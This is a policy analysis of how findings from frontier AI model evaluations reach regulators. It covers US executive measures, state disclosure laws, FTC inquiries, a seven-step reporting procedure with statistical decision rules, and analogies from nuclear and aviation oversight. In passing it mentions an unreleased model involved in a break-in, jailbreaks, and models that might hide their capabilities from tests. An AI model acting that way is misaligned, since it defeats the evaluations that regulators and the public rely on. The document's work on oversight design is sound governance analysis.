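Under one reported provision, which goes further than the order's text, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs during the review, and the developer's employees have limited access to it. This addresses the risk from companies' internal use of unreleased models, one of which took part in the Hugging Face break-in. But the government reportedly wants to review models as close to launch as possible, and by then a company's staff and agents may have been using the model for months.

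### One official with two jobs

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. The order reduces this problem a little by having three agencies share the work on the benchmark and requiring the director to consult other officials, but all of them are inside the government, and most work on security. If half the tasks in the classified benchmark were faulty, as they were in τ-Bench Airline, outside researchers could not find out.

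The Federation proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres as third-party assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work under long-term government contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the relevant agencies. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on fees from the developers whose models they assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, as there are currently no public ones.

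This would make technical errors easier to catch, though it would take some extra time and money. It would do less to secure political independence. The research centres are independent of AI companies, but they rely on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. An assessor that embarrassed the NSA would be criticising part of its main customer. Under the proposal, the benchmark would also still cover only cyber capability.

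### How much needs to be secret

There are some good reasons for secrecy. Published test items could end up in models' training data, which would make the results less reliable. The items may also draw on software flaws that the NSA knows about and nobody has fixed, and a detailed result could show an attacker which model to steal and what to use it for.

These reasons apply to test items and some results. They are much weaker for the definition of a covered model, the stages of the review, and how a company can contest a decision. Canada's institute makes a similar distinction between a test's method and its sensitive details.

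On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework, in a letter released by the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories range from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress. They accept that the government may need to withhold some parts, but want it to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argue that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to see the rules before it writes its own.

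The legal group Protect Democracy had already sued for the records under freedom of information law. In September it received 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), the pages disclosed little more than the involvement of two officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the chief technology officer Ethan Klein. Protect Democracy is continuing its lawsuit.

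Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats two companies alike. This matters more than usual because the White House has taken sides in public disputes with some developers. A company whose launch is delayed has no public rule to appeal to, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

### CAISSI in late 2026

CAISI has more experience of testing frontier models than any other civilian body in the federal government, but the order does not mention it and only requires the agencies to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. CAISI gets access to models through agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to share early versions of their models too, with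 the centre leading the evaluations.

CAISSI has few resources for this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Even if it spent its entire budget on them, CAISSI could cover the AI costs of only about 25 investigations a year like METR and Redwood Research's at OpenAI.

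The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. By August members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. NIST still publishes guidance on methods, but this guidance does not include results for particular models.

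Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

Both could be true. An independent institute is useless if nobody in power listens to it, and CAISSI was at some risk of being ignored. But a finding is worth less to outsiders if they suspect that someone edited it, and informal reporting leaves no record of who asked for what. The evidence for the arrangement is also thin. It comes from two anonymous people who have left, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The best sign of CAISSI's independence would be a published evaluation that was inconvenient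 for an American developer or for the administration. While it publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it has been silenced or has influence but works in private.

### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short accord with the president. He also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which presumably explains CAISSI's latest name. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

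1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from hacking other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

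The structure resembles banks' risk controls, and the third layer could make it harder for a signatory to refuse an outside assessor. But the outside auditor reports to the company's board. Published accounts of the accord mention no duty to send the findings to the government or the public, and no rule about who chooses the auditor. A developer could hire a lenient firm, have it report to the board and still meet its commitment.

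The accord creates no new legal requirements, although its text allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and his administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the accord makes self-regulation Washington's response to the summer's safety failures. The participants interpret it differently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

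### The Super Intelligence Force and an industry regulator

A few days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. 鲍's *“AI沙皇”人选定了！白宫成立“超级智能”工作组，计划120天拿出AI监管方案*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says the Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. That puts the deadline around the start of February 2027. Of its three vice-chairs, one deals with AI companies, one with operators of critical infrastructure, and the third, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, with consumer matters. The Force will also consult public interest and religious groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

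The Force is a policy task force and will not replace industry self-regulation. It may help evaluators most by reviewing how the government responds to warnings about cyber attacks, data leaks and jailbreaks. At present, a tester with an urgent finding might have to choose whether to report it to CAISSI, the NSA, CISA or the White House. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues that self-regulation can work but that safety and public trust also require government involvement.

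The administration has also considered a more formal body. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July on a plan modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The industry would fund the AI version, which would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body, with a council of independent technical experts and computing power supplied by the companies. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised his idea.

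Such a body could afford good testers and update its rules quickly. Its weakness would be that the companies it judged also paid for it and helped write its standards. The financial version works partly because the law requires brokers to join and lets the authority fine or expel them. An executive order probably could not give an AI body the same power over developers. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, officials circulated a draft order to create an AI body, but the order then stalled. No such regulator appeared to exist by early December.

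### What California makes developers disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its fuller duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to disclose their evaluations in three ways:

- They publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and how they use outside assessors. If they change it materially, they have to publish the change and their reasons within 30 days.
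- When they release a new frontier model, they publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved.
- They send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

Developers also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in immediate danger. They can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

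The Office of Emergency Services can study this material and pass it to other authorities, but it cannot demand a test of the model or stop a release. The attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to publish or report, making false statements about catastrophic risk, or breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, that is 0.0025% of revenue, compared with the EU's limit of 3%. The lawsuit, and the documents a court might make public, are probably a greater deterrent than the fine.

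SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further than SB 53. According to Lawfare, it would have required third-party audits and a way to shut a model down. An early draft of SB 53 also let the attorney general update its definitions, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the final law only has the state's technology department recommend changes to the legislature. This could become a problem if better training methods produce dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

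### Trust, and how much verification

The most detailed study of SB 53's implementation is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November. The paper argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, but that waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore aims to produce evidence for later rules. It lets companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their own safety practices, requires them to disclose what they did, and gives public bodies ways to check their claims.

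ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

ARI is right about routine checking. For example, a published summary may not show how many of a model's failures were refusals, and SB 53 does not require a developer to hand over the logs that would reveal it. The law also does not require an outside evaluator, so a developer can report that none was involved.

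SB 53 does make some lies riskier. Before it, a company could describe its safety tests loosely in a blog post with little risk. Now an employee who knows that the published summary is false has legal protection for reporting it, and the attorney general has a specific violation to pursue. A company would also have to publish its reason for a change like Anthropic's rewording of its higher biological threshold, if the change was material.

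Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger evaluation system and enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Several of them have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic and California's Office of Emergency Services.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, follows a similar model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Her office's announcement describes the main duties and penalties. The legislature amended the law after she signed it, so the amended text is the one that applies.

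| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Public disclosure | Safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new frontier model | Information about safety protocols, on similar lines |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | The state, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
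| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The biggest difference may be New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and is used to reading companies' risk reports and questioning them. California's emergency office is better prepared to respond to disasters than to handle disputes about elicitation. But neither state has a testing staff comparable to the British institute's, and New York's office will have to hire from the same small pool of experts. Ziosi and colleagues note that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

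### Subpoenas under consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the strongest power in the country to obtain evaluation records from a reluctant developer, although nobody designed it for that purpose. The agency enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began in the summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

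Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said that the inquiry could be costly and change how it designs its models.

Consumer law works well when a company's statements do not match its test results. If a developer advertised that its safeguards blocked nearly all harmful requests, while an internal report showed that they failed half the time, the FTC would have a fairly ordinary deception case. The state laws help by requiring developers to publish statements that the FTC can compare with internal records. The FTC could perhaps treat the promises in the White House accord the same way.

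The law does not work well against a company that honestly describes a dangerous model. The FTC would have to argue that releasing the model was unfair, which means showing substantial harm to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. It would probably need outside testers to show this. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. The FTC's chairman is also a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to cooperate with the companies he is investigating.

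### Bills in Congress

Congress does not appear to have passed any law that requires testing of frontier models or overrides state laws on them. The Congressional Research Service describes two proposals on testing. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers transparency, assessment and security testing. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor, told Fortune that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

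The White House prefers a single, light federal standard. Its March 2026 policy framework would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies, according to an unreviewed summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Developers fairly complain about following different rules in each state, and a single federal duty to report incidents would be simpler for everyone. But if Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without an equivalent, American developers would lose their main legal duty to tell the public how they tested a model. The FTC could still punish false statements, but companies could avoid that risk by saying less about their testing.

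## Passing findings from evaluator to regulator

None of the four jurisdictions appears to have published a complete procedure for passing findings from evaluator to regulator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes the closest thing to one. The proposal concerns licensed private bodies that would check AI systems against set requirements, but much of it would also suit a state institute. The seven steps below draw on it and on the practice of testing laboratories.

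### Step 1: agree the threshold and the decision rule

The developer knows the model best, but it would be setting a limit on itself. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress, under which the government would act only on a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The potential harm would have to be at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model that helped unskilled criminals break into one hospital at a time might never meet that threshold.

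The regulator is usually the best body to set the threshold for intolerable risk, because it can take the evaluator's advice, revise the threshold as tests change and defend it in court. The evaluator knows which differences a test can detect, and *AI Safety Institutes* suggested that institutes help determine which risks are intolerable. But how much risk the public should bear is a political question, and an evaluator that answers it may be accused of pursuing an agenda. A legislature has the most authority to answer it but may take years. Some companies would welcome a decision from the regulator. Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said on a Lawfare podcast that companies and academics would love regulators to tell them which evaluations they need.

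The regulator also has to decide before the test what it will do if the margin of error includes the threshold. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for accrediting laboratories, explains that the same measurement can pass under one decision rule and fail under another. ILAC therefore expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before measuring. The customer chooses it and bears the risk of a wrong decision. For AI tests, the regulator is in the customer's position.

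In its test plan, the evaluator should record the threshold, the rule, and the point at which testing will stop. According to Martino Lena, the decision to stop is one of the value judgments that developers now make largely by themselves.

### Step 2: state the finding and its conditions

An evaluator can report a verdict, such as "unsafe", or only the evidence. A verdict is easier to act on, but it hides the margin of error and in effect lets the evaluator make the regulator's decision. Evidence alone, such as a table of scores, may mean nothing to the lawyer who has to use it. A short statement in a fixed format avoids these problems: "With safeguards off, this version found the flaw in 88 of 196 short programs, or 45% (95% interval 38–52%). We did not test attacks on live networks." The full test report can follow as an annex.

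Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version, uses and conditions the evaluator examined, and keep the results of planned tests separate from those of later exploration. They also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid outcome, so that a developer cannot escape a bad result by withholding access. This works only if the regulator has specified consequences for that outcome, because without them a developer still benefits from withholding access.

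### Step 3: tell the right people in time

Evaluators in cyber security often tell the developer first, because it can fix the fault and early publicity helps attackers. Telling the regulator at the same time stops the developer from sitting on the finding. The best order depends on how serious the finding is, so the parties need a scale before testing starts. The deadlines here are only a suggestion:

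| Severity | Example | Who hears | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | An agent is attacking real systems, or anyone can use a new jailbreak to get help with a weapon | Developer, regulator and security agency together | 24 hours |
| Serious | A score is above the threshold, or its margin of error includes it | Developer and regulator together | Three working days after the evaluator has checked the logs |
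| Ordinary | A weakness leaves the model well below the threshold | Developer; the regulator gets a summary | Every three months |

Sharing findings with more people helps catch more problems but makes leaks more likely. If evaluators sent every finding to the regulator immediately, its staff might also miss the urgent ones.

Developers' commitments do not replace such a scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a high mark to a policy, evidently Anthropic's, that promised to publish summaries and notify the US government. A British or Australian regulator would need its own agreement to be notified.

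### Step 4: let the developer answer

A developer may know that the evaluator received a faulty copy of the model or misread a log. If the developer answers before the regulator sees the finding, the regulator gets a report with fewer errors, but the developer gains time and a chance to negotiate the wording. It is usually better to send the finding to both at the same time and attach the developer's answer a week or two later. In an emergency, the regulator should impose temporary limits first and hear the developer afterwards.

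The developer should be able to correct errors and dispute conclusions, but not veto them. For technical disputes, Kalkar and colleagues propose a panel of evaluators who took no part in the original test. They adapted the idea from British financial regulation, where the regulator can require an expert review of a firm. A panel takes time and draws on the same small pool of experts, so it makes sense only for disputes that could change the decision.

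### Step 5: decide

Suppose the threshold is 50% and the model scores 45% on 196 items. The standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55/196), or about 3.55 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 38–52%.

JCGM (2012), a guide from the international committee on measurement uncertainty, explains how to calculate the probability that a true value is beyond a limit. Here, the measured success rate is 5 points, or 1.41 standard errors, below the 50% threshold. On a normal curve, about 92% of the probability lies below the threshold, so the probability that the model's true success rate is 50% or more is about 8%. This assumes that the regulator knew little about the model beforehand and that random variation is the only source of error.

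The regulator could have chosen any of three rules:

- **Act on the estimate.** The score is below 50%, so the regulator does nothing.
- **Act if the upper bound crosses the threshold.** The upper bound is 52%, so the regulator imposes limits, such as restricting the model to approved users. On a test of this size, any score from about 43% upwards has this effect.
- **Test further under temporary limits.** The interval includes the threshold, so the regulator imposes limits for two weeks while the evaluator runs 1,000 new items. It then acts on the new estimate.

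The table shows how often each rule would lead to the wrong final decision for models of different ability. A false alarm means restricting a model below the threshold, and a miss means leaving a model above the threshold unrestricted.

| True success rate | Possible error | Act on the estimate | Act on the upper bound | Test further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | False alarm | 0.3% | 19% | Under 0.1% |
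| 45% | False alarm | 9% | 70% | 0.1% |
| 52% | Miss | 26% | 0.6% | 9% |
| 55% | Miss | 7% | Under 0.1% | 0.1% |

Further testing looks best overall, but it would place a model with a true rate of 45% under temporary limits 70% of the time, a drawback the table does not show.

The choice therefore depends on what each error costs. Suppose that unnecessary limits would cost the developer and its customers £10 million, and that a miss would cost the public £200 million. For the model that scored 45%, acting on the estimate has an expected cost of 8% of £200 million, or £16 million. Acting on the upper bound has an expected cost of 92% of £10 million, or about £9 million. If two weeks of limits and a new test cost £2 million and prevent any harm in the meantime, the third rule has an expected cost of about £6 million, which is the £2 million plus 1.8% of £200 million for a remaining miss and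 3.7% of £10 million for a false alarm.

With these invented figures, further testing is the cheapest rule if a miss would cost between about £40 million and £380 million. If a miss would cost less, the regulator should take no action, and if it would cost more, the regulator should impose the full limits immediately. Real regulators will rarely have such precise figures, but they can often tell whether a miss would be twice as bad as a false alarm or a thousand times as bad. They should also remember that a company harmed by a false alarm has lawyers to argue its case, while the people harmed by a miss may never learn about the test.

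The 8% may also be much too low. If ten of the model's 108 failures were refusals that an attacker could have bypassed, its score would be 98 out of 196, or 50%.

A fine requires more certainty than a temporary limit. ILAC gives the example of speeding tickets, which police should issue only when they are highly confident that the driver was speeding, because the case may go to court. For similar confidence that the model is above 50%, it would have to solve at least 112 of the 196 items, or 57%. A regulator could use the same test to justify temporary limits from 43% and a penalty only from 57%.

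Such a rule for penalties gives developers a reason to prefer small tests. With only 50 items, a model would have to score 64% before the whole interval was above the threshold. The regulator should set a minimum number of items. Some measurement rules already set a similar requirement. One for fuel and other liquids requires the uncertainty to be less than a fifth of the largest permitted error.

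*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that, besides imposing limits or fines, regulators could require more safeguards or further training of the model.

### Step 6: retest after a fix

The original evaluator knows the fault and can retest quickly, so it is adequate for a simple fix. A disputed result should go to a second evaluator, which has no earlier finding to defend. Either way, the test needs new items, because the developer may have trained the model on the old ones. Kalkar and colleagues also want the evaluator to check that the fix has not caused related faults.

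The regulator has to limit the number of retests or count all the results together. Otherwise, a developer could keep resubmitting the same model until it passes by chance. If passing means scoring below 50%, a model with a true success rate of 52% has a 26% chance of passing a single test of 196 items and about a 60% chance of passing at least one of three.

### Step 7: publish what is safe to publish

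Publishing a finding immediately warns users but may also help attackers. If the regulator waits for a fix, a slow developer can keep the finding secret for months. Publishing at the time of the decision is a reasonable default, with a fixed deadline for releasing anything the regulator holds back.

Kalkar and colleagues propose giving different audiences different versions of the evaluation report. The developer, the evaluator's supervisor, and any regulator or court that has to act on the report would get the full version. A hospital that uses the model would learn how the model performs there, but would not see the developer's trade secrets. The public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations. Unresolved disagreements would stay on the record.

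### Joining the roles: French nuclear safety

In France, an expert institute, IRSN, assessed nuclear risks and a separate regulator, ASN, made the decisions until the two merged into a single authority, ASNR, on 1 January 2025. A merged body can act faster, and its experts know what the decision-makers need. The trade union CGT opposed the merger, arguing in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN* that the person who decides should not control the risk assessment.

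Parliament responded by separating the roles inside the new authority. Under the final text in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation de la gouvernance* (2024), when the authority's own staff assess a case, one person is responsible for the assessment and another for the decision. The authority must publish the assessment at the same time as the decision unless it chooses a different time.

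According to OPECST's *Présentation du projet de règlement intérieur* (2025), the authority's president, Pierre-Marie Abadie, told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the first draft of the authority's internal rules had been too rigid. The draft had wrongly implied that experts only carried out orders from the staff handling a case. Under the revised rules, experts and staff discuss each request and exchange information throughout, and experts can raise safety concerns they weren't asked about. Closer contact makes an assessment more useful, but it also gives decision-makers more chances to influence it.

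The merged body still needs outside help. La Lettre's *L'ASNR cherche un appui technique sur le dossier des EPR2 de Gravelines* (2026) reports that in October the body sought an independent firm to examine the power company EDF's environmental study for two new reactors.

In its first-year report, ASNR says that it kept all its work going during the merger. That is evidence of competent management but not of independence. A better test of independence will come when an expert assessment is an obstacle to a reactor that the government wants.

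The comparison with AI has limits. A reactor stays in one place, needs a licence and goes through years of review, while a new AI model may replace the last one within months. UK AISI also relies on developers' goodwill for access, which IRSN's experts did not need from reactor operators. If UK AISI merged with a regulator, it could therefore lose developers' cooperation. The EU's AI Office, which already combines both roles, could easily copy the French rule by putting different people in charge of the test and the decision in each case.

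### Leaving the checks to the manufacturer: the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated much of its certification work to employees of aircraft manufacturers, because they know the aircraft and the agency could not afford enough engineers to replace them. Boeing paid the salaries of its employees who did this work on the FAA's behalf.

The 737 MAX had new flight control software that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The House of Representatives' transportation committee found that delegation had created conflicts of interest and weakened the FAA's oversight. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules, giving the FAA a say in who does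 the work and penalising managers who interfere.

Delegation had worked for many aircraft before, and it was only one of the causes of the crashes. But the case shows that a regulator with full legal power can still miss a change that only the manufacturer knows about. An AI regulator that relies on developers' tests has the same weakness, so developers need to be required to report important changes, and the regulator needs to run some tests of its own.

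AI developers' tests are in one way less reliable than Boeing's delegated checks, because developers mostly choose their own tests and thresholds. The FAA had formally appointed Boeing to do its checks, and Boeing's employees had to apply detailed public standards. The FAA could also ground every 737 MAX in the country, but no regulator can recall the copies of an open-weight model.

### Investigators who can only recommend

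The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents but cannot order anyone to act on its findings. It has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, since 1975. One reason is that the FAA, as the regulator, may have contributed to an accident by approving a bad design. Similarly, an AI regulator that had cleared a model would have a reason to doubt a later finding that the model was dangerous.

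The Board's recommendations are hard to ignore because the department has to answer them in writing within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. Requiring regulators to answer AI institutes' findings in the same way would give the institutes influence without turning them into regulators. The deadline would have to be much shorter, perhaps ten working days, because 90 days could be most of the time that a model remains its developer's best.

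Air accident investigators have two advantages that AI institutes lack. They have a legal right to the wreckage and flight recorders, and they start from an accident that everyone agrees happened. An AI institute often reports a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, which makes its recommendations easier to dismiss.

The best arrangement for AI is probably to separate testers from decision-makers, whether in one body or two. The law would require testers to report serious findings to the decision-makers, and would require the decision-makers to respond.

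### Will developers stop cooperating?

The main objection to such a duty is that developers will refuse voluntary tests if the results go to somebody who can punish them. Experience in aviation gives this some support. In the 1970s American pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could penalise them, so NASA began collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names, and the FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations. Promises like these work less well in AI, because only a handful of companies could be the source of an anonymous report about a frontier model.

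But keeping regulators out has not guaranteed access either. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) cited reports that three of the four main developers had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the pre-release access it requested, even though it had no powers for them to fear. Kelly reported that access broke down again in September 2026, this time because of a request from the White House.

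Evidence from the EU weakly suggests the opposite. Within weeks of the Commission gaining its powers, OpenAI and Anthropic both let the EU's cyber security agency test their models. Companies may be more willing to volunteer when they could otherwise be forced to comply. But this is only one case, and the agency cannot fine the companies.

The usual reply to the objection is that findings protect no one if nobody has to act on them. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". That goes too far, since OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed faults found by UK AISI, which had no such powers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues more carefully that testing tools without the authority to act on findings give "only partial protection". It adds that even compulsory tests will not be enough if models can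 hide what they can do.

Both sides are partly right, because they have different findings in mind. Developers will usually fix a jailbreak voluntarily, but they may not voluntarily delay a profitable launch. The law could require testers to pass only serious findings to the regulator. It could also bar the regulator from basing a fine on anything the developer volunteered, unless the developer had lied or ignored an order. The regulator could still use such findings to restrict the model. Some developers might refuse tests even on these terms, so the regulator also needs the power to demand access.

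The legal power to request evidence does not guarantee that the evidence will be good. Kalkar and colleagues cite a state auditor in Michigan who asked the unemployment agency for data about its automated system. The agency depended on an outside developer for the data and did not provide complete and credible answers in time.

### Secrets and evidence in court

Some findings are too dangerous to publish, and some rest on classified knowledge of weapons. The regulator will need a few staff with security clearance and a secure place to read the full report. But a company can fairly object to a penalty based on evidence it is not allowed to see. The evaluator can often avoid this problem by repeating the test with unclassified items that measure the same ability. If that is impossible, the regulator may have to impose only temporary limits and let a judge examine the secret evidence in private.

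If a finding may be used in court, the evaluator should also keep the original logs unaltered, record who has handled them, and be able to prove which version of the model it tested. The company's own expert should be able to rerun the test. Someone who took part in the test has to be ready to explain it under cross-examination, so an institute that promises to help regulators will need to set aside staff time for this. A result from a test planned in advance will be harder to challenge than one found through later exploration, because the company cannot say that the testers went looking for a bad score.

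In lawsuits for damages, American courts cannot admit the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an air crash, but they can admit its investigators' factual findings. An AI institute could adopt a similar compromise, giving courts its logs and scores but keeping its opinions about blame out of the case. Its staff could then speak more freely to developers during a test.

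Companies may also use favourable findings in court. Connecticut's pilot scheme, which became law in May 2026, lets them use independent verification to support their defence in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to get tested, but also to look for a lenient evaluator.

### Capture by industry or by politicians

Evaluators, regulators and developers hire from the same small group of people. Kalkar and colleagues warn that many evaluators share friends, careers and ideas about AI risk with the staff they assess. Even an honest evaluator can overlook what everyone in that circle overlooks. ASNR nevertheless encourages people to move between the authority and the companies it oversees, because nuclear specialists are scarce too. Its ethics committee advises on individual cases. Besides setting cooling-off periods, AI institutes could hire some evaluators from other fields, such as medicine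 or accident investigation.

Politicians can interfere more directly, by delaying a report or asking for a softer summary. Moving the testers outside government reduces this risk but makes them more dependent on companies. Inside government, the best protection is a written record. If the institute logs every request to change a finding and sends the final version to the regulator and a parliamentary committee on the same day, a minister can still overrule the experts, but not secretly. The French rule that lets experts raise concerns without being asked is also worth copying, because politicians can suppress a finding most easily by never ordering the test.
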